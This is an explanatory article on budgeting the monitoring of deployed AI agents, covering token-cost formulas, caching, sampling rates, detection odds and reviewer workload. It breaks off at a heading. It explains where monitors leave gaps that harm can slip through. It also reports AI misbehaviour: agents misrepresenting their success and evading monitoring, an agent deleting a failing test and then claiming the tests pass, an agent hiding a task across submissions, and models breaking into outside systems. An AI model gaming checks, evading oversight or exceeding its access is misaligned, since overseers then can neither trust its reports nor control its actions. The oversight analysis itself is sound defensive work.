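# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents on a Fixed Compute Budget

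## What a monitoring budget has to cover

Many organisations monitor the AI agents they deploy, using rules, other models and people to flag behaviour that looks harmful. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, such as fixing a bug or sorting a mailbox, and tools such as a command line, a browser and an email account. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task.

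A deployed agent's tool calls act on real files, accounts and customers. A user may ask for something harmful, an outsider may plant an instruction in an email that the agent reads, or the model may take a step that nobody asked for. Checking every step carefully would catch more of these problems, but it takes money and time. The monitoring budget is the most money, compute or reviewer time that an organisation may spend on checking in a given period. Engineers usually express the cost of monitoring as overhead, which is its share of the cost of the monitored system.

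### What an agent run looks like

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. An event is one step of a trajectory that someone could check, usually a tool call or a model output.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a trajectory of 72 messages, numbered from 0, in which a user splits a phishing scheme into small requests to an agent. A language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools. The user asks for information about a firm's employee portal, then for an email to employees written as if from the IT department, then for a new email account, with unrelated harmless requests in between. At message 25, the agent agrees to send the email to the firm's staff. It then collects the passwords that come back and logs in to the portal. At message 67, it agrees to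 email the stolen data to the attacker, and the tool call at message 68 sends it.

Much of this would look like office work to someone reading one message at a time. The harm window runs from an agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harm, which here is messages 25 to 68. Timing matters because an alarm at message 71 may help with the clean-up, but it comes after the data has gone.

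### What a monitor reads and returns

A monitor is a rule, classifier, model or person that reads events or trajectories and flags suspicious ones. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which parts of the trajectory it reads, at which messages it runs, and how it scores what it reads. Their simplest monitor reads only the agent's current message. Others reread the entire conversation at every message, which gives them context but uses much more compute. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reads the whole conversation history, including the agent's chain of thought and tool outputs.

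In the experiments of Pramod and colleagues, the monitor returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and a score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. Recall is the probability that a monitor flags a harmful item it has read, and the false positive rate is the probability that it flags a harmless item it has read. Lowering the threshold usually raises both and never lowers either. Somebody has to look at the flags, so choosing the threshold is partly a staffing decision.

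### One rule about secrets

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that long predates language-model agents, checks a single execution of a system against a formal specification, either while the system runs or afterward from its log. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) contrasts it with classical verification, which is meant to cover every possible run of a system. Classical verification is mostly infeasible for an agent with a command line, but a monitor can still read the run the agent has just produced.

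*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, and represents the policy as a machine with two states. The machine starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has a transition for every kind of event except a send, so the machine rejects the run if a send occurs there.

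The version for agents is "no external send after reading a secret". Applied to an invented run, it goes like this:

| Event | Secret read so far? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent emails a progress note to a customer | No | Inconclusive |
| Agent opens a file of passwords | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Agent runs the program's tests | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Agent posts text to an outside website | Yes | False (violation) |

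The three possible verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) come from *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008). A monitor should return "false" only when no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, and "true" only when no continuation could violate it. Under the rule about secrets, the monitor can't return "true" until the run ends, because the agent might still read a secret and send something.

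The email and the web post in the table are both external sends, and they differ only in what the agent did beforehand. A monitor that looks at single events therefore cannot apply the rule. A monitor that was off when the agent opened the password file cannot apply it either, because the later post would look as innocent as the email. A gap is a stretch of events that the monitor did not observe. Running fewer checks to save compute creates gaps, which leave doubt even about the events that the monitor did read.

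The rule blocks every external send after the agent reads the secret, including harmless ones. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a more precise version that tracks where the secret goes. In its example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then repeats the identical upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because overwriting the file changed its label from public to sensitive.

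Formal rules of this sort are exact, but they can't assess what content means. An agent that writes malicious code into a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2 percent of trajectories in one benchmark of coding agents and 22.1 percent in another need a language model to inspect their content, and a monitoring budget has to cover those inspections.

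### Why checking costs something

In ordinary programs, monitoring overhead comes from the extra code that engineers insert to report each relevant event (instrumentation) and from processing those reports. Guan and Legunsen (2024) measured both in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, running the tests of 1,544 open-source Java projects against 160 specifications. With monitoring, the tests took 7.9 times as long in the median project, 23.6 times as long on average, and more than 5,000 times as long in the worst case. Instrumentation accounted for 60.5 percent of the total overhead.

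Those multiples overstate the overhead in a live service, because the median test suite ran for only two seconds and a deployed program is instrumented just once, at start-up. In 40.9 percent of the projects, the added time stayed below about 12.5 seconds, a level that earlier researchers had considered acceptable. Still, Bodden, Hendren and colleagues wrote in *Collaborative runtime verification with tracematches* that overhead kept monitors out of deployed code altogether. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) points out that overhead also changes the timing of the monitored program, which matters when that program has deadlines.

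One approach is to fix the overhead first and adjust the amount of checking to fit. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues let the user set a target overhead, then turned off monitoring of selected events for as short a time as the target permitted. An organisation does much the same when it samples its agents' trajectories to stay within a budget.

With AI agents, applying the rule about secrets takes almost no computation once the tool calls are in a log, although observing the calls closely enough can slow the work down, as system-call tracing did in the Tether experiments. The expense comes from language-model monitors, which have to read the trajectory. Providers charge for this by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so the bill grows with the length of the trajectories and the price of the monitoring model. According to Pramod and colleagues,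 prices per token differ roughly tenfold between tiers of models, so the choice of monitor can matter as much as the amount of text.

### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of events or trajectories that a monitor reads. It is easy to confuse with recall, which makes the monitor look better than it is. A company that reports reading 99 percent of its agents' traffic has given its coverage, but its monitor could still miss almost all the misbehaviour in that traffic.

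In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked an agent's tool calls against five general rules, one of which requires approval before any destructive action, such as a deletion. The tool calls came from recorded runs of an older model, GPT-4o, on a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. The checks covered every run except a few that contained no tool calls. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent).

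The monitor missed three in ten attacks even though it had read all of them. This was partly because the logs didn't record approvals, so the rules could do little more than flag risky kinds of action, such as moving money and sending email, which legitimate tasks also involve. Kekatos and colleagues judged the result good enough for picking out runs for human review but not for blocking agents automatically. Better logging might improve such a monitor more than a larger budget would.

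The sampling rate is the probability that a given event or trajectory is chosen for checking. A harmful trajectory is flagged only if it is sampled and the monitor detects it, so if sampling is random, the probability of flagging it is the sampling rate times the monitor's recall. A monitor with recall 0.8 that reads a random fifth of all trajectories flags a given harmful one with probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

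### Three scarce resources

Besides compute, which is billed directly, a monitoring budget has to cover delay. Delay comes mainly from online monitoring, which checks an action before it takes effect. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes how software holds an agent's operation, checks it with the monitors, and then releases or blocks it while the agent waits. If each check took two seconds, a run of 40 actions would last 80 seconds longer. The designer must also decide whether to release or block an action when a monitor doesn't respond in time. Releasing it gives up protection, but blocking it may stop legitimate work.

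Offline monitoring checks the record after the run. It doesn't delay the agent and can run when compute is cheap, but as Ferrando notes, it cannot prevent what the agent has already done in that run. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) places monitoring methods on a spectrum from completely synchronous, where the system waits for the monitor, to completely asynchronous. In between, a monitor that reads a few steps behind the agent cannot stop the action it is checking, but it may stop the agent's next one.

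In many systems, reviewers' time runs out first. Harmful trajectories are rare, so most flags fall on harmless ones. A false positive rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 flags per million harmless trajectories. By comparison, about 50 trajectories a week reach manual review in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic, after software has filtered out false positives, according to a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report at ai.rud.is (2026). Pramod and colleagues therefore use review capacity to set the tolerable false positive rate, then ask how much harm a monitor catches at that rate.

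A designer has to decide how much to check, what to check, and when. Published sampling rates range from nearly all traffic, in SecurityBrief New Zealand's account of OpenAI, to two in ten thousand for the least closely watched traffic, in ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic. The designer can select what to check at random or by risk. Many designs select with a cascade, a chain of monitors in which one that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious items to one that uses more. The share of items that a stage passes on is its escalation rate. For each kind of action, the designer must also choose between making the agent wait for the verdict and accepting that the verdict may arrive after the harm.

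### A running example

The decisions are easier to compare with figures attached. Those below are invented for illustration and describe no real company.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Trajectories per month | 1,000,000 |
| Actions per trajectory | 40 |
| Tokens per trajectory | 50,000 |
| Cost of running the agents | $1 per trajectory |
| Monitoring budget | 2 percent of that cost, or $20,000 a month |
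| Strong monitor | $0.10 per trajectory, recall 0.8 |
| Small monitor | $0.01 per trajectory |

Having the strong monitor read every trajectory would cost $100,000 a month, which is a 10 percent overhead and five times the budget. For $20,000, it can read 200,000 trajectories, or 20 percent. Alternatively, the small monitor can read all one million for $10,000, and the strong monitor can read 100,000 of them, or 10 percent, with the remaining $10,000.

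Both plans use the whole budget to run models, so the time people spend reviewing flags must be budgeted separately. The combined plan runs the small monitor on every trajectory but halves the number that the strong monitor reads. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the harmful trajectories are in the 10 percent that the small monitor selects for the strong one.

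## Working out what monitoring costs

The strong monitor in the running example costs $0.10 per trajectory because it reads 50,000 tokens once, at $2 per million. The same model would cost about twenty times as much if it reread the whole history after every action, and half as much if the organisation could wait for the verdict. A designer can work out these costs from a price list and a sample of past trajectories before choosing a monitor.

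### The cost formula

Pramod and colleagues count the tokens a monitor reads and the tokens it writes, multiply each by its price, and add up the results over every call to the monitor:

cost = p_in × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) + p_out × n × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of calls during the trajectory, and p_in and p_out are the prices of an input token and an output token. At call i, the monitor reads rᵢ tokens and writes a verdict of wᵢ tokens, including any reasoning. Some designs average several verdicts at each call, and n is the number of verdicts averaged.

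With a single reading at the end, k is 1 and r₁ is 50,000, so at $2 per million tokens the reading costs $0.10. If output costs $10 per million, a verdict of 100 tokens adds a tenth of a cent. Reading accounts for most of the cost here, but not in every design.

### Calling the monitor more often

To catch harm during the run, a designer can call the monitor after every action and show it everything so far. In the running example each of the 40 actions adds 1,250 tokens on average, so the first call reads 1,250 tokens, the second 2,500, and the last 50,000. The total is 1,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1,025,000 tokens, which costs $2.05, compared with $1 for the agent.

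A monitor called k times at even intervals over a trajectory of T tokens reads T × (k + 1) / 2 tokens. Calling it after every tenth action means four calls and 125,000 tokens, or $0.25. The cost rises quickly on longer runs. With 80 actions of the same size, the trajectory would be twice as long, but a monitor that reread everything after each action would read 4.05 million tokens and cost $8.10, about four times as much as it would for the 40-action run.

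Real trajectories don't grow evenly, and Pramod and colleagues note that a trajectory's actual shape matters more in practice than the worst-case growth rate. Text that arrives early uses the most compute because every later call reads it again. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 tokens come from one large file. The monitor reads about 1.4 million tokens over the run if the agent opens the file at its first action, compared with about 635,000 if the agent opens it at the last. Two agents with the same average trajectory length can therefore need very different amounts of monitoring compute, which is a reason to run the formula on real logs.

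### Caching repeated text

In the example, 975,000 of the 1,025,000 tokens are repeats of text the monitor has already read. With prompt caching, providers store the processed text and charge less for it when the next request begins with the same text.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes cost $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back cost $0.10. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the same four prices for the model the company recommends for everyday work.

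At those prices, the monitor that runs after every action stores each of the 50,000 tokens once, for $0.125, and reads 975,000 tokens from the cache, for just under $0.10. The total is about $0.22 instead of $2.05. The table gives the reading cost for several schedules and the share of the million trajectories that the $20,000 budget would cover at the lower of the two prices.

| When the monitor reads the history | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching | Coverage for $20,000 |
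|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 50,000 | $0.10 | No benefit | 20% |
| After every tenth action | 125,000 | $0.25 | $0.13 | 15% |
| After every fifth action | 225,000 | $0.45 | $0.14 | 14% |
| After every action | 1,025,000 | $2.05 | $0.22 | 9% |

Caching changes how often it makes sense to check, because it cuts the extra cost of going from a check every ten actions to a check at every action from $1.80 per trajectory to 9 cents. Even with caching, frequent checks more than halve the number of trajectories the budget covers, compared with one reading at the end.

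Caching saves less when a step takes longer than five minutes, such as running a ten-minute test suite, because the five-minute cache expires and the monitor must pay to store the whole history again. If that happened at every step, the bill would be about $2.56, more than without caching. With Anthropic's one-hour cache, which costs $4 per million tokens stored, the bill would be about $0.30.

These estimates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective on August 31, listed the previous model, Sonnet 5, at the same input price but with cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens. At those prices, the monitor that runs after every action would have cost $0.32 on Sonnet 5 and $0.48 on the older Sonnet 4.6, which was still listed.

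Batch processing offers another discount when the monitor's results aren't needed immediately. Anthropic charges half price if the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Reading each trajectory once, at the end, would then cost $0.05 instead of the standard $0.10 used in the running example, and the $20,000 budget would cover 40 percent of trajectories. Batch processing doesn't work when the agent has to wait for the monitor to decide whether to release an action.

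### What the monitor sees and remembers

The least expensive way to get a verdict after every action is to show the monitor only the newest event. The monitor then reads each token of the run once, which costs $0.10 in total, the same as reading the whole run once at the end. The monitor's instructions add to this because every call includes them. Sending 1,000 tokens of instructions 40 times without caching would cost another $0.08.

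The drawback of showing a monitor only the current message is the lack of context. When Pramod and colleagues allowed false positives on up to 10 percent of harmless trajectories, such a monitor caught 78 percent of the attacks that users had split into small requests. A monitor that saw the full history and judged the agent's current action caught 94 percent. At the cached prices above, the full history costs about 12 cents more per trajectory, which seems worth it if the budget allows it.

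Showing the monitor only the last ten events would cost four times as much as showing it the entire history with caching, even though it is less text. Each time the oldest event drops out, the beginning of the text changes, and the cache only works up to the first change. The monitor would therefore read about 444,000 tokens at full price, for $0.89.

The monitor can also keep a running summary. At each call, it reads the summary and the newest event, then writes an updated summary. With a 500-token summary, it reads about 70,000 tokens over the run, for $0.14, and writes 20,000 tokens, for $0.20. The total is $0.34, compared with $0.22 for the cached full history, because output tokens cost five times as much as fresh input and a hundred times as much as cached input. The summary is cheaper only when a run passes roughly 90 actions, because its cost grows in proportion to the length of the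 run, while the cost of the full history grows faster.

Summarizing the history affects detection as well as compute. A summary may omit the one detail that matters later. But Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept a cumulative record of suspicious behavior. The formal rule about secrets is the extreme case of a summary, since its monitor needs to store only one fact.

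### Reasoning and repeated verdicts

Once caching has reduced the compute a monitor needs for reading, writing can use more compute than reading. Pramod and colleagues tested four families of prompts, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step before giving a score. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trajectory a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

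Step-by-step reasoning made the output of the model Gemma 4 49 to 80 times as long and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6's output 38 to 113 times as long and lowered AUC in all four families, by 0.004 to 0.024. With one prompt, Qwen3.6's output rose from 235 tokens per trajectory to 23,573. At $10 per million output tokens, that raises the cost per trajectory from a quarter of a cent to 24 cents, which is more than the cost of cached reading after every action.

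The result comes from two fairly small models on synthetic trajectories, so it doesn't settle whether a stronger monitor would benefit from reasoning. It does show that reasoning can fail to help or even hurt, so a designer should test for a benefit before paying for it. Asking for a shorter answer in the prompt may not keep the cost down, either. A prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning but included a list of hypotheses to fill in produced about 52,600 tokens per trajectory on Qwen3.6, which would cost 53 cents.

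Averaging several verdicts also multiplies the output. Pramod and colleagues averaged five verdicts per score for the models they ran on their own hardware. Their formula multiplies only the written tokens by five, because a model run this way can read the text once and then generate several answers. A provider that returns one answer per request charges for reading the text each time. Five separate readings at the end of a trajectory would cost $0.50 without caching, or about $0.15 if the first request stores the text and the other four reuse it.

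Averaging several scores can give finer control over the threshold. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a single whole-number score per message, and no threshold worked well. At 9 it flagged about 14 percent of harmless trajectories, over the 10 percent limit. At 10 it flagged none of them, but its recall was only 0.55. Averaging isn't always necessary, though, since GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single scores and reached a recall of 0.96 within the limit. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Koran and colleagues in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times the improvement of combining three copies of one. Someone with the budget for three verdicts might do better to vary the prompts than to repeat the same one.

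### Choosing the model

The choice of model can affect cost more than all of these decisions. The table shows what it costs to read the example trajectory at Anthropic's November 2026 prices.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | One reading at the end | After every action, no caching | After every action, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.005 | $0.10 | $0.016 |
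| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $2.05 | $0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.40 | $8.20 | $0.70 |

Checking the trajectory with Haiku after every action costs less than a fifth as much as having Sonnet read it once. However, Haiku's input price rises to $0.50 per million tokens for any request over 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the entire request. Increasing a request from 99,000 tokens to 101,000 therefore raises its input cost from about one cent to about five.

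Price lists don't include recall, though, and the strong monitor's recall of 0.8 is an assumption of the example. A designer has to measure each candidate's recall and false positive rate before the cost per trajectory is very useful.

### Overhead in ordinary software

The compute a language-model monitor uses can be predicted from its token count, but the overhead of a conventional runtime monitor is much harder to predict. In a study of 1,544 Java projects, Guan and Legunsen ran each project's own tests with and without JavaMOP, a monitoring tool that inserts its reporting code as a program loads. JavaMOP checked rules for using Java's standard library correctly, such as the rule that a program must lock a shared collection while stepping through its items.

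The added time was 18.9 seconds in the median project. In 12 projects it was an hour or more, and one test suite that normally took 47 seconds needed an extra 28.7 hours. These figures may make JavaMOP look better than it is, because the researchers excluded about 2,000 of their initial 7,533 projects where it failed or found no events to check.

Guan and Legunsen checked whether project characteristics such as the amount of code, the number of tests and the number of monitored events predicted the overhead. Across all the projects, every correlation was weak. After they removed outliers, the best predictor was the number of monitors the tool created, with a correlation of 0.53. An organisation that wants to use this kind of monitor should therefore measure the overhead on its own software.

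A profiler showed where the time went in 1,525 of the projects:

| Activity | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Inserting the reporting code (instrumentation) | 60.5% |
| Handling events and monitors | 15.5% |
| Running the project's own code and tests | 9.8% |
| Waiting for locks | 9.3% |

The remainder went to smaller tasks. In roughly the slowest 4 percent of projects, however, checking took longer than instrumentation, and the project with the 28.7-hour delay spent a day checking a single rule. Inserting the code before the tests began cut the overhead by a factor of eight on average, not counting insertion time, but the method failed on 253 of the 1,532 projects where the researchers tried it.

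A language-model monitor costs money for every trajectory, so its total cost grows with traffic, unlike instrumentation, which a deployed program needs only at start-up.

Both kinds of monitoring involve a lot of repetition. Guan and Legunsen recorded 3.4 billion sequences of events, of which only 0.13 percent were distinct. During testing, checking the same sequence against the same rule again can't reveal a new bug, so a better tool could skip it. They point out that repeated checks are still useful in deployed systems, where the aim is to respond to a violation or an attack each time it happens. For agents, caching reduces the compute needed for rereading, but the monitor still has to evaluate each new action in context.

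### The cost of reviewing alerts

The cost formula leaves out human review of the flags. Suppose 10 of the million monthly trajectories are harmful and the strong monitor has a false positive rate of 1 percent. If it checked every trajectory, it would flag about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would go through about 1,250 flagged trajectories for each harmful one.

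On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless trajectories, almost 99 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent in the example. Misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic, so Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the proportion of harmful trajectories.

The $20,000 budget pays for only 20 percent coverage, which reduces the number of alerts to about 2,000. On average, 1.6 of them are real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 330 hours, which would occupy two people full time. Full coverage would require about 1,670 hours of review.

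At an assumed $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, as much as 100 readings by the strong monitor at $0.10 each. Reviewing 2,000 alerts would then cost $20,000, doubling the total bill. Reviews cost as much as monitoring when the false positive rate is 1 percent, since one reading in a hundred then leads to a review. With Haiku at half a cent per reading, reviews would cost more than monitoring at any false positive rate above 0.05 percent.

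Reviewers' time is often a tighter limit than compute. Compute prices have been falling, and a team can buy more compute in an afternoon. Hiring and training reviewers takes longer, and a person who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may read the next alert less carefully. Software filters can greatly reduce reviewers' work. At Anthropic, about 50 trajectories a week reportedly reach manual review, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

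An organisation can also use the number of reviewers it has to work out the highest false positive rate it can handle. One person with 160 hours a month can review 960 alerts. If the monitor reads 200,000 trajectories a month, its false positive rate must stay below about 0.5 percent. If it reads all one million, the rate must stay below about 0.1 percent. Increasing coverage without adding reviewers therefore forces the designer to raise the alert threshold, which may lower recall on every trajectory the monitor reads.

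Some monitors flag too many harmless trajectories even at their strictest threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 2 percent of harmless trajectories, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those 2 percent. In the tests with planted instructions, Pramod and colleagues found an extreme case where a monitor gave the top score to 63 percent of harmless trajectories. They set a generous limit of 10 percent on false positives, which would mean 20,000 false alerts in the running example at 20 percent coverage. Most of their main monitors could meet a 2 percent limit in only a minority of the random samples used to set thresholds, so the 1 percent assumed here may be hard to achieve.

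Monitors can also raise alerts when the agent refuses a harmful request. In another test, Pramod and colleagues took harmful trajectories and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these trajectories, at thresholds meant to flag at most 10 percent of ordinary harmless ones. The request may deserve attention, but the agent did nothing harmful. If one in a hundred sampled trajectories contained such a refusal and the monitor flagged 30 percent of those, reviewers would have 600 more alerts to read each month, which would take another 100 hours.

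## How likely a given sampling rate is to catch harm

In the running example, the strong monitor can review 20 percent of trajectories within the budget. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how often the harm occurs. A random sample of that size will almost certainly include some cases of a harmful behavior that appears in hundreds of trajectories, but it will probably miss one that appears only once.

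### The detection formula

Suppose k of the month's trajectories are harmful, the sampling rate is s and the monitor's recall is r. Any particular harmful trajectory then escapes with probability 1 − sr. If the draws and the monitor's misses are all independent, every one of the k escapes with probability (1 − sr)^k, so:

P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − sr)^k

In the running example, sr is 0.16, so the monitor catches at least one of ten harmful trajectories with probability 0.83. Raising that probability to 95 percent takes 18 harmful trajectories. On average, the monitor first catches harm at about the sixth case (1 / 0.16 = 6.25), so a harm that occurred once a month would go on for about half a year before being flagged.

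The assumed recall of 0.8 is close to a result in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). In that study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rated the safety of its own conversations after each response. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful.

The table shows what happens to detection in the running example as the budget changes.

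| Monthly budget | Sampling rate | Chance of catching a single case | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | Cases needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% | 0.80 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 2 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.83 | over 0.99 | 18 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.57 | over 0.99 | 36 |
| $5,000 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 74 |
| $2,000 | 2% | 0.016 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 186 |

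Mertz and Nunes (2021) note in *Tigris* that sampling overhead falls linearly as the sample shrinks. The chance of catching a single case also falls linearly, so halving the budget halves that chance. If a behaviour occurs a hundred times, halving the budget barely changes the chance of catching at least one case, and even with a tenth of the budget that chance is four in five.

Some misbehaviour is common enough for a tiny sample to find it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. If one of those behaviours were as common in the running example, the strong monitor would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case by reading 186 random trajectories,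 which would cost $18.60. The budget is therefore more than enough to find out that the behaviour exists but too small to stop it case by case, because even spending the full $20,000 would leave 84 percent of the cases unflagged.

Very low sampling rates can reliably find only very common behaviour. Even with perfect recall, a monitor that samples 0.2 percent of traffic has a 95 percent chance of catching a behaviour at least once only if it occurs about 1,500 times. At 0.02 percent, the behaviour must occur about 15,000 times. The commentary at ai.rud.is reports both rates for parts of Anthropic's internal traffic, although Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of that monitoring.

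### Evidence from sampled software monitors

Engineers have used sampling to find bugs in running software for years, and their results show the same difference between rare and frequent events. In *Software Monitoring with Bounded Overhead*, Callanan, Dean and colleagues tested a monitor on a program that made an illegal memory access ten times a second for ten seconds. The share of these accesses that the monitor caught rose steadily with the overhead they allowed, until it caught nearly all of them. But a developer needs only one report to start fixing the bug, and a monitor with a 5 percent chance of catching each of 100 violations has a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one. This assumes a constant sampling rate. Callanan and colleagues point out that tools that lower their rate over time are less likely to catch late violations.

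*GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that engineers at Google, Apple, Mozilla and Meta built to find memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The tools guard a small random sample of the blocks of memory that a program requests. They are extremely unlikely to detect any one instance of a bug, but they run on so many phones, browsers and servers that they have found thousands of bugs that all other methods had missed.

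Serebryany and colleagues say that the tools find frequent bugs but miss most others, and they don't regard the tools as a defence against attacks. An organisation that samples its agents at a low rate faces the same limits, and has far fewer runs to make up for that rate. Sampling can show it what its agents do often, but gives it little protection against a single serious act.

Averages can hide this weakness. *HardRace* (2024) includes tests of ProRace, a sampling tool that looks for data races, which are bugs where two threads access the same memory without coordinating and at least one writes to it. ProRace's average probability of detecting a race was 52.0 percent at a sampling rate of 1 in 100, 29.4 percent at 1 in 1,000 and 20.9 percent at 1 in 10,000. Cutting the sampling rate a hundredfold reduced the average probability by only about 60 percent, whereas the formula predicts a 99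 percent reduction for a single event.

Those figures are less reassuring than they look, because the test programs included patches that made the races occur quickly, and because the figures are averages over races that may differ greatly in how often they occur. Suppose half of an organisation's harmful behaviours occur 1,000 times a month and the other half occur once. Cutting the budget in the running example from $20,000 to $2,000 lowers the average detection probability only from 0.58 to 0.51, because the frequent behaviours are still almost certain to be detected. The probability of detecting each of the rare behaviours falls from 0.16 to 0.016.

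### What to sample

The formula assumes that the monitor samples whole trajectories, but a designer could also sample single calls, parts of a run, or whole accounts. This choice can affect the chance of detection more than the size of the budget does.

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. They involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor that samples whole runs at 0.2 percent has only a 1.4 percent chance of reading at least one of seven such runs. If it samples single calls at the same rate, it has a 63 percent chance of reading at least one call from a run of 500. One of Anthropic's runs went past 1,800 actions, and the chance for a run of that length is 97 percent.

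A monitor can read a call from a harmful run and still miss the harm. If only five of the run's 500 calls show anything wrong, sampling 0.2 percent of calls gives about a 1 percent chance of reading one of those five. The monitor then has to recognise what it reads. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of one model's actions during the attack, but only about 1 percent of another's. With those flagging rates and the same sampling, if all 500 calls belonged to the attack, the chance of at least one flag would be 39 percent for the first model and 1 percent for the second.

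A single call also lacks the context needed to apply a rule like the one about secrets. The designer can include the history up to the sampled call, but the monitor then has to read more tokens. In the running example, a randomly chosen call and its history average about 25,600 tokens, or half a trajectory. With the tokens it would use to read 20 percent of trajectories in full, the monitor could read about 1 percent of calls with their histories.

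Sampling calls would let the monitor look at some part of 32 percent of runs instead of 20 percent. But most of those readings would stop well before the end of the run, and the monitor can only catch harm that has already happened by the sampled call. Sampling calls is therefore more likely to catch harm than sampling whole runs only if the harm is visible by about the 18th of the 40 actions. If the harm shows only in the last five actions, the monitor has about a 5 percent chance of reading the evidence, compared with 20 percent when it samples whole runs. Sampling whole runs is the better default when the organisation checks runs after they finish.

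Sampling short stretches is a good compromise when the evidence sits close together. In *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find data races by checking randomly chosen stretches of a program's record. Any stretch that contains two memory accesses is enough to judge whether they are properly coordinated, because that depends only on the events between them.

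The number of stretches the method needs is proportional to ln(1/δ) / ε, where δ is the acceptable probability of missing the problem and ε is the share of events that would have to change to make the record free of races. With δ at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, the expression is about 300, before a constant factor, however long the record is. If a smaller share would have to change, the method may still find a race but gives no guarantee.

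An agent's misbehaviour sometimes fits in a few consecutive steps, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test and says in its next message that all the tests pass. Breaking the rule about secrets can take much longer, because hundreds of harmless steps can separate reading a secret file from sending its contents.

Other harms are spread across many trajectories. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, Anthropic's risk report describes attacks through compromised accounts, several of which the company caught only by looking at many requests over time. To find attacks like these, a monitor has to read an account's trajectories together. But if it samples 20 percent of accounts, it has at most a 20 percent chance of catching an account with ten harmful trajectories. Sampling trajectories individually would give the 83 percent in the table, but only if each one looks harmful by itself. If each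 looks harmless, recall is close to zero.

Designers can also sample at two levels. On Android phones, GWP-ASan switches on in one of every 128 process launches and then guards a sample of the memory blocks within that process. Serebryany and colleagues did this to save memory and spare users repeated crashes. However, a bug that occurs a hundred times in one process goes undetected if GWP-ASan is off in that process. An organisation that checks a few agent runs closely can likewise miss harm that occurs many times in a run it didn't choose.

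### What a clean result proves

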